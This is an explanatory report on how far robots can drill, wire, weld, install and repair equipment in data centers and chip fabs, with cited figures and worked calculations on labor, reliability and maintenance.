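Most pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from threaded rods, and each rod needs a hole in the concrete ceiling. A worker drilling by hand stands on a ladder or lift and pushes a heavy drill upward. In late 2020, the toolmaker Hilti introduced Jaibot, a robot that drills these holes. Hilti says a worker uploads the plans from design software, loads the job onto a tablet and positions the robot with a total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances. The robot can scan for pipes and beams before it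 drills. A newer generation is still semi-automated, according to liechtenstein.li's *Hilti launches new drilling robot*.

*Putting Robotics to Work at Central Health at Hancock* (Clark, 2025) describes a contractor's pilot in Austin, Texas. One operator used the Jaibot robot to lay out and drill 355 of the 378 overhead holes on the lower level in 12 working hours, or about one every two minutes. The robot also shortened the schedule by roughly two weeks because it doesn't need marks on the floor to find its position, so the crew could drill the ceiling before pouring the ground slab.

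Data centers also need thousands of holes in the floor, mainly to bolt down server racks. The toolmaker DEWALT and the startup August Robotics have built a mobile robot that drills them to within about 3 millimeters of the planned position. *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that 12 robots had drilled 108,000 holes by January, with 99.97% of them in the right place. According to the companies, four robots can do in seven to nine days what takes a crew eight to nine weeks, including layout.

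The drilling robots completed ten phases of data center construction for one large technology company and saved 80 weeks in total, an average of eight weeks per phase, according to Building Design+Construction's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction*. On one project, the cost per hole fell from $65 to $20. With about 10,800 holes per phase, that saves nearly half a million dollars per phase. This is small next to the cost of a large data center, so the eight weeks are probably worth more to the owner than the money, if later work can start earlier.

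These figures also suggest that the robots were idle most of the time. If four robots drill 10,800 holes in eight days, each drills about 340 a day. At that rate, 12 robots would drill all 108,000 holes in about 26 days. But the fleet took about a year, according to Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers*. Some of the robots may have been added late, and the others presumably sat idle until the next floor was ready.

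A robot can drill floors more easily than ceilings, because its weight pushes the bit down and it doesn't have to reach past installed pipes. Some of the floor holes are for legs that hold up the overhead services, so the ceiling needs less drilling.

Drilling robots are still uncommon on building sites. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* lists ceiling drilling among the single-task robots that companies have piloted but not widely deployed. The contractor DPR planned to test DEWALT's robot in 2026, Fast Company Middle East reports. In June, robots from the German company Fischer were drilling in a Frankfurt office building, according to The Construction Index's *Fischer robots at work in Frankfurt* (2026). Small machines doing repetitive jobs have had the most success, according to Thibault's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026), and drilling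 fits that pattern.

### From the hole to the wire

After drilling, a worker cleans the hole, sets an anchor, screws in a rod and attaches a hanger. The elevator maker Schindler has automated the first part of a similar job. Its installation robot travels up the elevator shaft on a winch, drills holes in the concrete walls and sets the anchor bolts for the guide rails. Technicians put the robot into the shaft and later install the rails, doors and wiring themselves. An empty shaft suits a robot because it has four known walls and no other trades working in it, while the space above a factory ceiling is much more crowded.

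Programmable machines can bend conduit accurately in a workshop, but an electrician still has to carry each piece to its place, hold it against the hangers and clamp it. In *Robotics For Systems Integration In Buildings*, Muthumanickam, Boyd and Pless of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory explored ways for robots to install rigid electrical systems, as part of a program on factory-style construction. Rigid systems avoid the hardest part of the electrician's job, handling the cable.

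For large cables, a winch already supplies the force. Workers thread a rope through the conduit, tie it to the cables, feed them off their drums, add lubricant and watch for trouble. Friction at the bends makes a pull hard to judge. If a cable enters a bend with tension T₁, it leaves with tension

T₂ = T₁ × e^(μθ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. US electrical rules allow up to 360 degrees of bends between access points. With a coefficient of 0.35, bends adding up to 360 degrees multiply the tension by nine. With 0.5, which is plausible for a poorly lubricated cable, they multiply it by 23. So a dry patch near the start of a run can be enough to stop the pull or damage the cable. A sensor on the winch can measure the total tension, but not where the problem is. Crews work this out partly from experience and partly by talking to whoever is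 feeding the other end.

A patent on uspto.report describes a robot that would pull wire between conduit openings on a building site and plan its route to minimize travel and the number of pulls. A patent doesn't have to show that the machine works well. Route planning is the easier part of the job, since ordinary software can do it.

Once the cable is in place, an electrician strips the insulation from each wire, fits the bare end into a terminal or crimps a lug onto it, and tightens the connection. The closest thing to a robot electrician in regular use is a robot that Chinese power companies use to connect new wires to overhead lines without switching off the power. A crew parks a truck, raises the robot on an insulated boom and selects the connection points on a screen. The robot then strips the line and fastens a clamp to it, changing tools between steps. The main benefit is that nobody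 has to touch a live wire. Overhead lines are unusually easy to handle because they are stretched between poles and keep a predictable shape.

American utilities and contractors have tried more specialized machines. ULC Technologies worked with the New York utility Con Edison to develop a cable-splicing machine that won an industry award in 2024, according to The Robot Report. ULC has also built a robot that positions solar panels, but people still fasten them and make the electrical connections. The contractor Tri-City Electric removes old cable from industrial plants using cutters that workers control remotely. EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* cites these cutters as an example of machines that contractors buy mainly for safety.

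Testing wiring is already partly automatic, since an instrument applies a voltage and calculates the resistance of the insulation. But an electrician has to isolate the circuit, open the panel, attach the leads and put everything back afterward. The obstacle to automating the rest is mostly this manual work, since a general AI model could probably interpret the readings today.

### Why cable is hard to handle

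A robot can describe the position of a rigid part with six numbers, three for its location and three for its orientation. A cable has no fixed shape, so the robot has to track its whole curve. Even a crude description using 20 points takes 60 numbers, and they change whenever the cable touches something. The robot also has to predict how pulling one end will move the rest, which depends on the cable's stiffness, weight and what it is resting on.

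Cable also springs back, so its end moves when the robot lets go to change its grip. An electrician holds the cable in place with the other hand, or bends it a little too far so that it relaxes into the right position. The amount of extra bend needed depends on the type of cable and the temperature.

The last centimeter is often the worst, because the hand hides the plug from the camera and the plug hides the socket. Suppose a gripper holds a cable 50 millimeters behind the tip of the plug, and the cable between them bends by two degrees. The tip moves by

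50 mm × tan 2° ≈ 1.7 mm

A small plug may have only a few tenths of a millimeter of clearance, so a larger positioning error would make it miss the socket. Gripping the plug itself removes most of this error but hides more of what the camera needs to see. People finish inserting a plug by touch.

### How well can robots plug in a connector?

Robots can plug in connectors reliably when the parts are rigid and easy to reach. Rivière and Denain describe an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of connector (USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C) with 100% success. Each insertion took 27 seconds, which is very slow, but at that speed a robot would still plug in nearly 2,700 connectors in a 20-hour day. The more serious limitation is that the connectors were rigid, so the robot didn't have to control a cable bending and pulling on the plug.

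Other robots have handled flexible cables. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables on the front panel of a computer. The Chinese battery maker CATL has put humanoids on a production line, where they insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. The company claims 99% reliability at human speed. At that rate, if a pack had 20 such connectors and the robot couldn't retry, about 18% of packs would have at least one bad connection. A factory can catch those with an electrical test at the end of the line. It can also present every pack in the same position, which a building contractor can't do with a junction box.

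Rivière and Denain's own cabling test requires a robot to connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop PC, where space is tight and the view is poor. The computer must then start and work normally. No robot had attempted the whole task by February 2026, and Rivière and Denain rated it "significant limits in lab", the second-lowest of their five levels.

That rating probably still holds, because the gains in precision made in the fall came mostly in simulation. MicroAGI's work on swapping Ethernet cables and Foxconn's work on assembling servers are still under way and don't yet have measured results. They do suggest that robots will handle data cables before power cables. An Ethernet plug is light and standardized, and it clicks when it is in, whereas a heavy power cable has to be forced into position before anyone can bolt it down.

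Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robot learned to insert a key without force sensing, so better training might solve more of the problem than roboticists once expected. But a key doesn't bend, so this is better evidence about handling tight clearances than about handling cable.

### The evidence from wire harnesses

A wire harness is the bundle of wires that carries power and signals around a car or other machine. Harness makers have had decades to automate the work, and they make large numbers of identical products indoors, on flat boards at waist height. Machines cut the wires, strip them and crimp on the metal terminals, and some can push simple wires into plastic connectors. An automatic tester checks the finished circuits. But people still do most of the routing in between by hand, laying the wires around pegs on a board, separating the branches and wrapping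 them in tape.

The dependence on people became obvious in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted wiring harness plants there. Volkswagen and BMW had to stop some production lines in Germany because they couldn't quickly get harnesses elsewhere.

This history suggests that routing cable is hard to automate even in good conditions, and a building site is much worse. But low wages are another explanation. Carmakers buy most of their harnesses from countries where labor is cheap, so a robot would save little. An American electrician costs many times as much per hour, and a delayed data center costs far more than a delayed harness, so a robot too expensive for a harness plant might still be worth buying for a fab. The harness industry's experience is also limited evidence about whether new robots can learn to route wires, because the older ones followed fixed programs and could not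 adjust to a wire that had moved.

### Pipes and ducts

Pipe is easier for a robot to handle than cable because it keeps its shape. Welding pipe is one of the most automated jobs in the building trades. Fabs use orbital welding for much of their stainless steel tubing. A fitter cuts the two ends square, lines them up and clamps a welding head around the joint. Argon keeps air away from the hot metal, both inside and outside the tube. When the fitter presses a button, an electrode travels once around the tube. The machine lowers the current along the way because the tube is getting hotter and would otherwise melt too deeply.

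At a typical speed of about 125 millimeters a minute, the welding electrode travels around a half-inch tube in roughly 20 seconds. Suppose the whole joint takes 15 minutes, including cutting, cleaning, aligning and filling the tube with argon. A machine that welded instantly would then save only about 2% of the time. To save much more labor, a robot would have to do the preparation.

Larger pipes need several welding passes. In a workshop, rollers turn the pipe under a torch that stays at the top, where the molten metal is easiest to control. A pipe already in a building can't turn, so the torch has to go around it, including underneath, and needs clearance on every side. Pipeline builders use machines that crawl around the joint on a metal band, but a welder usually travels with the machine and corrects it. These machines work well in an open trench but are much harder to fit between a wall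 and other pipes.

Fitting pipe is harder to automate than welding it. If a 6-meter pipe is half a degree off, its far end is about 52 millimeters out of place. The last piece in a run is especially hard to fit because it has to meet two fixed ends, each of which may be slightly off in position and angle. A pipefitter measures the gap, trims the piece, hangs it from a hoist, and then pushes, levers and clamps it until both joints line up. A robot could take the measurements with a laser scanner, and a hoist could carry the weight, but nobody seems to have combined a scanner and hoist with an arm that can nudge a heavy pipe into line. Workshops have machines that align flanges with straight pipe, but those parts arrive one at a time on a conveyor.

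The last step in installing a run of pipe is a pressure test. The crew caps the open ends, isolates any delicate instruments, fills the pipe with water or gas and raises the pressure, often to 1.5 times the design pressure when testing with water. They then watch the gauge and walk along the pipe looking for leaks. A computer can easily run the pump and record the pressure. A mobile robot with a camera could do some of the leak inspection, but tightening a leaking joint would involve the same problems of reaching and gripping.

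Ducts follow much the same pattern. Machines in sheet metal workshops cut steel from a coil and fold it into straight sections, and people make or finish the odd-shaped pieces. On site, a crew raises each section on a lift, joins it to the last one and seals the seam. Duct is lighter than pipe of the same size, so lifting it is less of a problem for a robot, but a large section dents easily and blocks the view of the joint. Sealing is probably the easiest step to automate because it resembles the spraying that robots already do on drywall.

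### When could a robot wire a house?

The best-known forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a fall 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. One task was to install the electrical wiring in a new home, with only a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would have. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 17 years, or by about 2040. Nearly all the other tasks had at least a 50% chance within ten years.

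The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A robot could meet that standard years before a contractor could buy one. The 17-year estimate is also less precise than it sounds. Each task received about 250 estimates, from AI researchers rather than experts in wiring, and the wording of a question changed the answers a lot. Half the respondents were given a probability and asked when the event would become that likely, and the other half were given a year and asked how likely the event was by then. When asked about machines that could outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied an even chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34.

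The forecast also predates most of the recent progress. The researchers surveyed expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, ten years longer than to wire a house. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Understanding AI reported. The mathematician guided the work, and the survey's wording ruled out such guidance, but the researchers were still clearly far too cautious about mathematics. They may also have been too cautious about wiring, although robots have improved much less than mathematical AI.

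AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has since announced results from 1,580 researchers questioned in 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The announcement doesn't give a new date for house wiring, and a 2024 survey would also predate robots that learn short tasks from a few minutes of demonstrations.

An even chance of a laboratory demonstration by 2040 now looks somewhat low. Many of the skills, such as drilling a stud, stapling a cable and pushing a wire into a terminal, resemble short tasks that robots are starting to learn. But wiring a house takes thousands of such steps, and a hidden mistake could start a fire. Most new American houses use light, flexible cable that an electrician can pull through open wooden walls by hand. A robot that could wire such a house would still have to learn to mount steel conduit and pull much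 heavier cable before it could wire a factory.

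## Can robots commission and repair factory equipment?

Robots can inspect factory equipment and do a few routine maintenance jobs, but people still do nearly all the installation and repair. Software can often identify why a machine is misaligned or which part has probably failed, which could shorten installation and repair well before robots can open the machine.

### From crate to production

One of the hardest machines to install is the High-NA EUV scanner, which the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The first commercial one reached Intel's Oregon site in more than 250 crates, which filled 43 freight containers, according to Intel (2024). It weighs over 150 metric tons. All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* (2024) reports that ASML delivered it in December 2023 and that assembly took nearly five months.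 Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports a crew of 250 ASML and Intel engineers. If they had all worked full time, the assembly would have taken about 200,000 hours of labor, though many were probably there for only part of the job.

After assembly, engineers still have to calibrate the machine and prove that it works. The Belgian research center imec received a newer High-NA scanner in March 2026 and expected to have it fully qualified by the fourth quarter, according to Silicon Saxony's *An important milestone on the industry’s path to the Ångström era* (2026). More established models can take less time. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus made its first exposure with an EUV scanner about three months after delivery, which its chief executive called unprecedented. But a first exposure comes well before a machine is ready for production.

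Most chip-making tools are much simpler. A typical tool arrives in tens of crates and takes a specialist team several weeks to install, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Hamling, in *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*. At $300,000 each, installing 2,000 tools would cost $600 million. *Supporting Tool Installation for a semi-conductor leader*, by the engineering company Arcadis, lists more than 850,000 working hours for tool installation at one fab in the United States. That is 2 to 3% of the 30 to 40 million hours it takes to build a large fab, although this fab may have been smaller and the total may leave out the toolmakers' own engineers.

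Each step of an installation combines judgment with handwork:

| Step | What someone has to decide | What someone has to do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in | Which crate comes next and what route it takes | Unpack, lift, roll and clean the parts |
| Leveling | Which foot to adjust, and how far | Turn the feet |
| Hook-up | Whether each line matches the drawing | Join the lines and stop leaks |
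| Power-up | Which circuit to switch on next, and what an alarm means | Attach meters, reseat plugs, swap faulty boards |
| Calibration | What the errors are and which settings correct them | Attach instruments, move parts that have no motor |
| Qualification | Whether the results meet the specification | Fix whatever made a test fail |

Leveling is a simple example. If two of a machine's feet stand 2 meters apart and one is 0.1 millimeters too low, the machine tilts by 50 millionths of a radian. An electronic level can measure the tilt, and a short program can calculate how far to turn the foot. But someone still has to fit a wrench onto the foot, which may be behind a pipe.

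Calibration needs much less handwork. One of the things engineers calibrate on a scanner is overlay, the alignment of each printed layer with the one below it. They print marks on a test wafer and measure how far each mark lands from its target. For a mark at position (x, y), a simple model of the sideways error is

error = T + M × x − R × y

where T is a shift of the whole pattern, M is a stretch and R is a small rotation. With hundreds of marks, a computer can estimate all three and change the machine's settings to cancel them. To pass Intel's acceptance tests, a newer High-NA scanner had to achieve an overlay of 0.7 nanometers and print 175 wafers an hour, according to Bits&Chips' *Intel begins acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*. The scanner's own motors make most such corrections. If the errors don't fit any pattern the software knows, a part may be loose, and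 then a person has to go in and find it.

Chipmakers and their suppliers already use software for some of this judgment. Applied Materials (2018), which makes chip-making tools, said data analysis had reduced troubleshooting during start-up enough to shorten the overall process by 25%. The company sells this service, so the figure is probably better than typical. According to TrendForce, the Korean memory maker SK hynix has made the rollout of AI software part of the performance targets for staff who qualify equipment. In Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects*, the project manager Mark Mak expects AI to plan installation sequences, predict delays and reschedule later tasks. All of this work can be done remotely, and Mak expects people to keep doing the physical work over the next few years.

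### A repair, step by step

Vacuum pumps are a good example of a repair because every fab has a great many of them, usually on the floor below the cleanroom. When one starts to fail, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Detect. Sensors show that the motor is drawing more current than usual.
2. Diagnose. A technician works out whether a bearing is wearing out or powder from the process is blocking the exhaust.
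3. Reach. The technician gets to the pump, which may stand behind pipes, cables and other pumps.
4. Open. After closing the valves and flushing out any toxic gas, the technician undoes the flanges.
5. Replace. The old pump comes out on a cart or hoist and a new one goes in, with new seals.
6. Close. The technician tightens the bolts a little at a time in a crisscross order, so that the seals compress evenly.
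7. Test. The technician checks for leaks and confirms that the chamber reaches its normal vacuum.

Software can do the first step and much of the second. It can also do part of the last. To measure a leak, a technician closes off the chamber and watches the pressure rise. The leak rate is

Q = V × ΔP / Δt

where V is the chamber's volume and ΔP is the rise in pressure over the time Δt. If the pressure in a 50-liter chamber rises by 0.01 millibars in 100 seconds, Q is 0.005 millibar-liters per second. This gives the size of the leak but not its location. To find it, the technician sprays a little helium on one joint after another until a detector connected to the chamber picks it up. A robot arm could probably do that fairly soon, since spraying takes no force and the detector gives a clear signal.

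The middle steps are much harder for a robot. They involve heavy parts, hidden bolts, and seals that a scratch can ruin, and each step depends on the one before.

In a case study from the pump maker Edwards, unplanned repairs at one fab took 18 hours, compared with 11.5 for planned maintenance. Edwards was promoting its own services, and one fab is a small sample. The case study also described poor communication between the cleanroom staff and the crew on the floor below, so better coordination might save some of the extra 6.5 hours without a robot.

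### Why breakdowns are harder than production

A maintenance robot might see a particular fault once a year, while a robot on a production line handles the same few parts thousands of times a day. The latest EUV scanners have more than 100,000 components, according to Hamling, and many of them can fail in more than one way. Robots therefore have very few recordings of each failure to learn from.

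Common faults still account for much of the work, so a robot could be useful without knowing how to fix every fault. If a robot learned the 50 most common repairs on a machine, and these covered 80% of breakdowns, the fab would need people on call at all hours for the other 20%. Those jobs would probably take longer than average and need the most experienced technicians, so staffing would fall by much less than 80%.

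Age makes matters worse. Bolts corrode, seals stick, and earlier repair crews leave behind parts that don't match the drawings. Take a cover with 20 bolts, each with a 2% chance of having seized. The chance that at least one has seized is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

A robot that could remove every free bolt but no seized ones would need help with a third of such covers. A mechanic who feels a bolt stick may work it back and forth, oil it, heat it or drill it out, and has to judge how much force the bolt can take before its head snaps off. If the head snaps, a ten-minute job can take all afternoon. Rusty bolts are common in refineries and steelworks but rare in new chip factories.

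The failed part may also be hard to reach. Technicians once had to take apart a large part of an EUV scanner to replace its collector, the mirror that collects the light, according to a 2019 account from EUV Litho. ASML then added doors for easier access. It also changed the system that supplies tin to the light source so technicians could refill it without letting air into the vacuum chamber. Both changes would help a robot at least as much as they helped people.

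Even ASML's specialists need time to get a new type of machine running steadily. High-NA scanners were available to customers 84% of the time in July 2026, which means about 27 hours of downtime per machine per week (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). ASML's target for the fourth quarter was 90%, or about 17 hours, and its longer-term goal is 93%. It has been trying to reduce both planned maintenance and unusually long interruptions, partly by passing on what its engineers learned from older scanners, so some of the downtime comes from a lack of experience.

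### Many robots inspect, few repair

Inspection robots are already common in heavy industry. Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal regularly patrol power stations, refineries and factories, where they read gauges, take thermal images and detect gas leaks by sound. Drones photograph wind-turbine blades, and crawlers with magnetic wheels measure the thickness of steel tanks. Many of these robots follow their routes autonomously, and people investigate any problems the robots flag.

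Inspection is easier than repair because the robot touches very little and can usually try again. It can retake a blurred photograph of a gauge in a few seconds, but cross-threading a bolt during a repair can delay the work by a day.

Inspection can still reduce repair work by turning surprise breakdowns into planned jobs. In Edwards' case study, a planned job took 11.5 hours of labor and a breakdown took 18. Ignoring a false warning takes no work, so acting on warnings saves labor only if more than about 64% of them are right. A fab would accept many more false alarms than this threshold allows, because a stopped tool can cost far more than the technicians' time, and the pump may be due for service anyway.

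The best-known robot for hands-on maintenance in fabs is Dextro, from the American toolmaker Lam Research. Several advanced fabs were using it by December 2024, according to *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024). Dextro is an arm on a cart that a technician wheels up to one of Lam's etching machines, which use plasma to carve patterns into wafers. The arm installs parts that wear out, tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum chamber and cleans deposits off the chamber walls. When people tighten those bolts by hand, the error rate is as high as 5%, according to Lam's announcement in Semiconductor Digest.

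A technician operates Dextro throughout, so it does more to prevent mistakes than to save labor. The work is also more structured than most maintenance. Lam designed both the robot and the etching machines and knows where every bolt is, and the technician does the job on a schedule rather than in response to an unknown fault.

Samsung wants to go further. It has set up a robotics team to reduce the manual work left in its fabs, including equipment maintenance and parts supply. It plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, test their technology in 2027 and start using robots in 2028, according to *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이호길, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that preventive maintenance will probably come first. *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (Asia Business Daily, 2026)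 describes a plan Samsung presented in March for humanoids to inspect equipment.

The wider industry is more cautious. Preventive maintenance in fabs still relies heavily on manual work, according to SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials companies. A white paper from SEMI's Korean branch and other industry groups attributes this to a lack of standards, because each toolmaker and chipmaker has its own procedures and data formats. The headline forecast in Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* is that automation will take eight years, until about 2034. Samsung's plan is compatible with that forecast if its first robots do only a few simple jobs in 2028.

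Data centers are a more promising place for repair robots because much of their equipment slides in and out of standard slots. Robots have fetched and loaded backup tapes for decades, and the Chinese company Alibaba has shown one that replaces failed hard disks. A disk sits in a known position and has no bolts or pipes. But a leaking cooling pump in a data center is as awkward to repair as one anywhere else.

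Robots also repair the front edges of wind-turbine blades, which rain and grit wear away. Companies such as Aerones and Rope Robotics hoist a robot along the blade on ropes. A crew controls it from a safe place as it sands the damaged edge and applies a new coating. Blades suit robots because they are smooth, exposed and similar from one turbine to the next. The robot spares technicians from hanging on ropes, but the crew still has to transport it, attach it and decide what to repair.

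Robotics companies rarely publish how often people step in during repairs. Such a figure would hardly apply to Dextro and the blade robots, because a person is in charge from start to finish, as with teleoperated machines on the seabed.

### Can AI find the fault?

Engineers already do much of the diagnosis of complex machines remotely. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, when a machine breaks down in Arizona, the company's first-line engineers work on site while a second-line engineer studies the machine's data remotely and coordinates the repair. The local teams solve about 95% of problems and pass the rest to ASML's regional support network. A general AI model with access to the same data could do part of the second-line engineer's job without a robot.

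ASML uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, and its engineers use chatbots to search its technical records. It is also developing AI agents to find the root causes of problems. But its engineers check the AI's conclusions against physical rules, and the company says that newer systems such as EUV still depend heavily on human experts. One likely reason is that the AI has few past failures to learn from. Only ten High-NA scanners were running in September 2026, according to van Gerven.

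AI can also help with a rare fault by choosing a sensible order of checks. To find a single fault as quickly as possible on average, a technician should start with the check that has the highest value of

probability that this is the cause ÷ time needed to check it

Suppose a pump has three possible faults: a worn bearing (50% likely, 60 minutes to check), a blocked filter (30%, 10 minutes) and a bad sensor (20%, 5 minutes). Checking the likeliest cause first, then the next likeliest, takes 66 minutes on average. Checking the sensor first, then the filter and then the bearing, takes 43 minutes. Good mechanics weigh likelihood against checking time by instinct, and software can do the same with thousands of repair records, provided that those records include how long it takes to reach each part.

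Controlled studies of mechanics using AI are scarce, and the nearest evidence comes from related jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) had Siemens factory workers look for defects in pictures of electronic products. Workers whose AI marked the suspicious area were 7.7 percentage points more accurate than those whose AI gave only a score. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as a software company gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained the most.

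Neither group had to open a machine, so the gains for repair could be quite different. But if less experienced technicians also gain the most, AI could let a fairly new technician do repairs that now need an expert. The technician would wear a camera and do the physical work, following the AI's instructions on what to check next. This needs no progress in robotics, so it will probably spread well before robots can do the repairs.

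### Who repairs the robots?

Robots also add to the maintenance work. In Figure's trial at BMW, the humanoid's forearm failed more often than any other part, because it packs motors, electronics and constantly flexing cables into a small space. Hands are likely to have the same problem. A robot that grasps something every 20 seconds for 7,000 hours a year closes its hand about 1.3 million times.

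Few companies publish how long their robot hands last or how many technicians their fleets need. Amazon, which has more than a million warehouse robots, said that a highly automated warehouse in Louisiana needed 30% more maintenance, reliability and engineering staff than its older sites. This is only indirect evidence, and most of Amazon's robots are simple wheeled machines with many fewer joints than a humanoid.

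Without good data, the size of the problem has to come from a calculation. If each robot needs h hours of a technician's time for every 1,000 hours it works, a fleet needs

technicians = N × H × h / (1,000 × W)

where N is the number of robots, H is the hours each robot works in a year and W is the hours of repair each technician can do in a year. The table assumes a million robots that each work 7,000 hours (20 hours a day for 350 days) and technicians who each do 1,500 hours of repairs. The last column compares the repair time with the human labor that a robot saves if it takes five times as long as a person.

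| Repair hours per 1,000 hours worked | Technicians for a million robots | Robots per technician | Share of saved labor spent on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,700 | 214 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 47,000 | 21 | 5% |
| 40 | 187,000 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 467,000 | 2 | 50% |

AgiBot's tablet-loading robot gives a rough idea of h for today's robots. Its downtime was below 4% over more than 140 hours. If a technician had worked on the robot throughout that downtime, h would be about 40. The true h for that period is probably lower, because downtime also includes waiting and restarting software. But 140 hours is less than a week of continuous work, which is too short for many parts to wear out, so h could be higher over a whole year.

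The United States has roughly half a million industrial mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights. At 100 repair hours, a million robots would need nearly that many technicians. The robots would still save some labor, but they would replace electricians and pipefitters with robot mechanics, who are also skilled and scarce. At 10 hours or fewer, repairs would be a minor cost.

Robot hands that wear out quickly might be a bigger problem for the factories that make them than for the technicians who replace them. If each hand lasts 1,000 hours, a two-handed robot would go through 14 hands a year. A million robots would need 14 million, so the manufacturer would have to produce or rebuild about 38,000 a day. If swapping a hand takes 15 minutes, replacing both hands would add only half an hour of work per 1,000 hours of use. Rebuilding the worn hands in a workshop, at two hours each,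 would add another four hours.

Robots could eventually do much of this work themselves. A robot is easier to repair than most factory equipment because it can usually be on a bench, its maker knows every part, and thousands of identical robots provide many examples of each fault. If repair robots take s times as long as a human technician, the share of the whole fleet that has to do repairs is

h × s / 1,000

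With h at 40 and s at 5, this is 20%, so a million working robots would need another 250,000 to maintain the whole fleet. If s stayed at 5, they would need another million with h at 100, and with h at 200 every robot would be repairing other robots. Slow robots therefore have to be very durable before they can do all of their fleet's maintenance.

Identical robots also share their defects. If a bad batch of bearings or a faulty software update stops the working robots, it may stop the repair robots on the same day. The owner would therefore still need some human technicians to get the first few running again.

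## Can factories be designed so that robots can build and maintain them?

Engineers can design factories to avoid much of the hardest manual work if they build the same design many times. Offshore oil companies have designed equipment for robots for decades, and data center builders now do much of their wiring and piping in factories. But some of the manual work just moves to a workshop, and new designs do little for existing plants.

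There are four main methods, and each leaves some work on site.

| Method | Handwork that disappears | Handwork that moves to a workshop | Handwork that stays on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefabricated modules | Some measuring, setup and rework | Mounting, wiring and piping equipment | Foundations, lifting, joining modules, final tests |
| Connectors made for machines | Splicing, and lining parts up by feel | Assembling the connectors | Bringing the two halves together |
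| Routes a robot can reach | Threading cable through conduit, reaching around obstacles | Very little | Laying, joining and fastening cable and pipe |
| Repair by replacement | Taking a machine apart where it stands | Finding and fixing the failed part | Isolating and swapping the module |

### Prefabricated modules

Power rooms suit prefabrication because a large data center needs many nearly identical ones. In a conventional project, electricians work on site to install the switchgear, transformers and backup batteries and wire them together. A supplier of modular rooms does this in a factory, switches on the finished room to test it, and ships it by truck. The site crew then lifts it onto a foundation, bolts it down and connects it.

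*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that building a 50-megawatt data hall this way as far as possible would cut on-site work on building services from 12,000 hours per megawatt to 4,500, and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. The total cost would fall by only about 8%, from $14.6 million per megawatt to $13.5 million. Prefabricating only the power rooms would save about 5%. These figures come from a model, not from records of finished projects, but they are more modest than most suppliers' claims.

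The cost falls much less than the on-site hours because the equipment costs about the same wherever it is installed. Factory wages are only slightly lower than site wages ($33 an hour against $34), and the module supplier adds a profit margin. The labor saving comes mainly from faster work in the factory. People still work many of the 375,000 hours removed from the site, but they work them in the factory, where parts can be arranged for a robot.

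Amazon's Project Houdini prefabricates the server hall with racks, cables and lighting installed. According to internal documents described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026), it could save up to 50,000 electrician hours per data center. Channeliam puts the conventional method at 60,000 to 80,000 hours of labor, so saving 50,000 would remove most of it. Bontigui and colleagues give a similar saving per module, which seems too high for a unit about 14 meters long.

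Crews still have to commission the whole plant on site. A factory can test a power room by itself, but the grid connection, generators and large batteries are connected only at the site. Technicians also have to check that every device reports correctly to the building's control system. A large site can have hundreds of power distribution units, each with dozens or hundreds of points to check. AI could probably do much of this checking, since most of it is done on a screen.

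### Connectors made for machines

On the seabed, a standard from ISO (2002) defines the handles, rotary drives and hydraulic plugs that remotely operated vehicles use.

Oil companies can avoid slow manual splicing by using electrical connectors that a vehicle can join on the seabed. Without one, a ship has to raise both cable ends to the surface so technicians can splice them. This requires extra cable and good weather, according to TE Connectivity (2015), which makes such connectors. AOG Digital's *Subsea Redesign Underway for Floating Offshore Wind* describes a Baker Hughes design in which the vehicle flushes the joint with seawater, fresh water and ethanol before insulating oil goes in.

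The delicate work moves to the factory that makes the connector. JPT's *Subsea-Fiber Wet-Mate Connectors Require Careful Design To Balance Cost, Performance* describes one that joins 12 optical fibers. The core of each fiber is 9 thousandths of a millimeter wide, and a particle half that size can block the light, so workers clean every part twice and assemble the connector in a clean room. To qualify, it had to survive 750 connections in ordinary conditions and another 250 at 450 bar in sand and silt. Connectors for a dry factory should be cheaper because they don't need to withstand such pressure, although those for ultrapure gas would also need to be made with great care.

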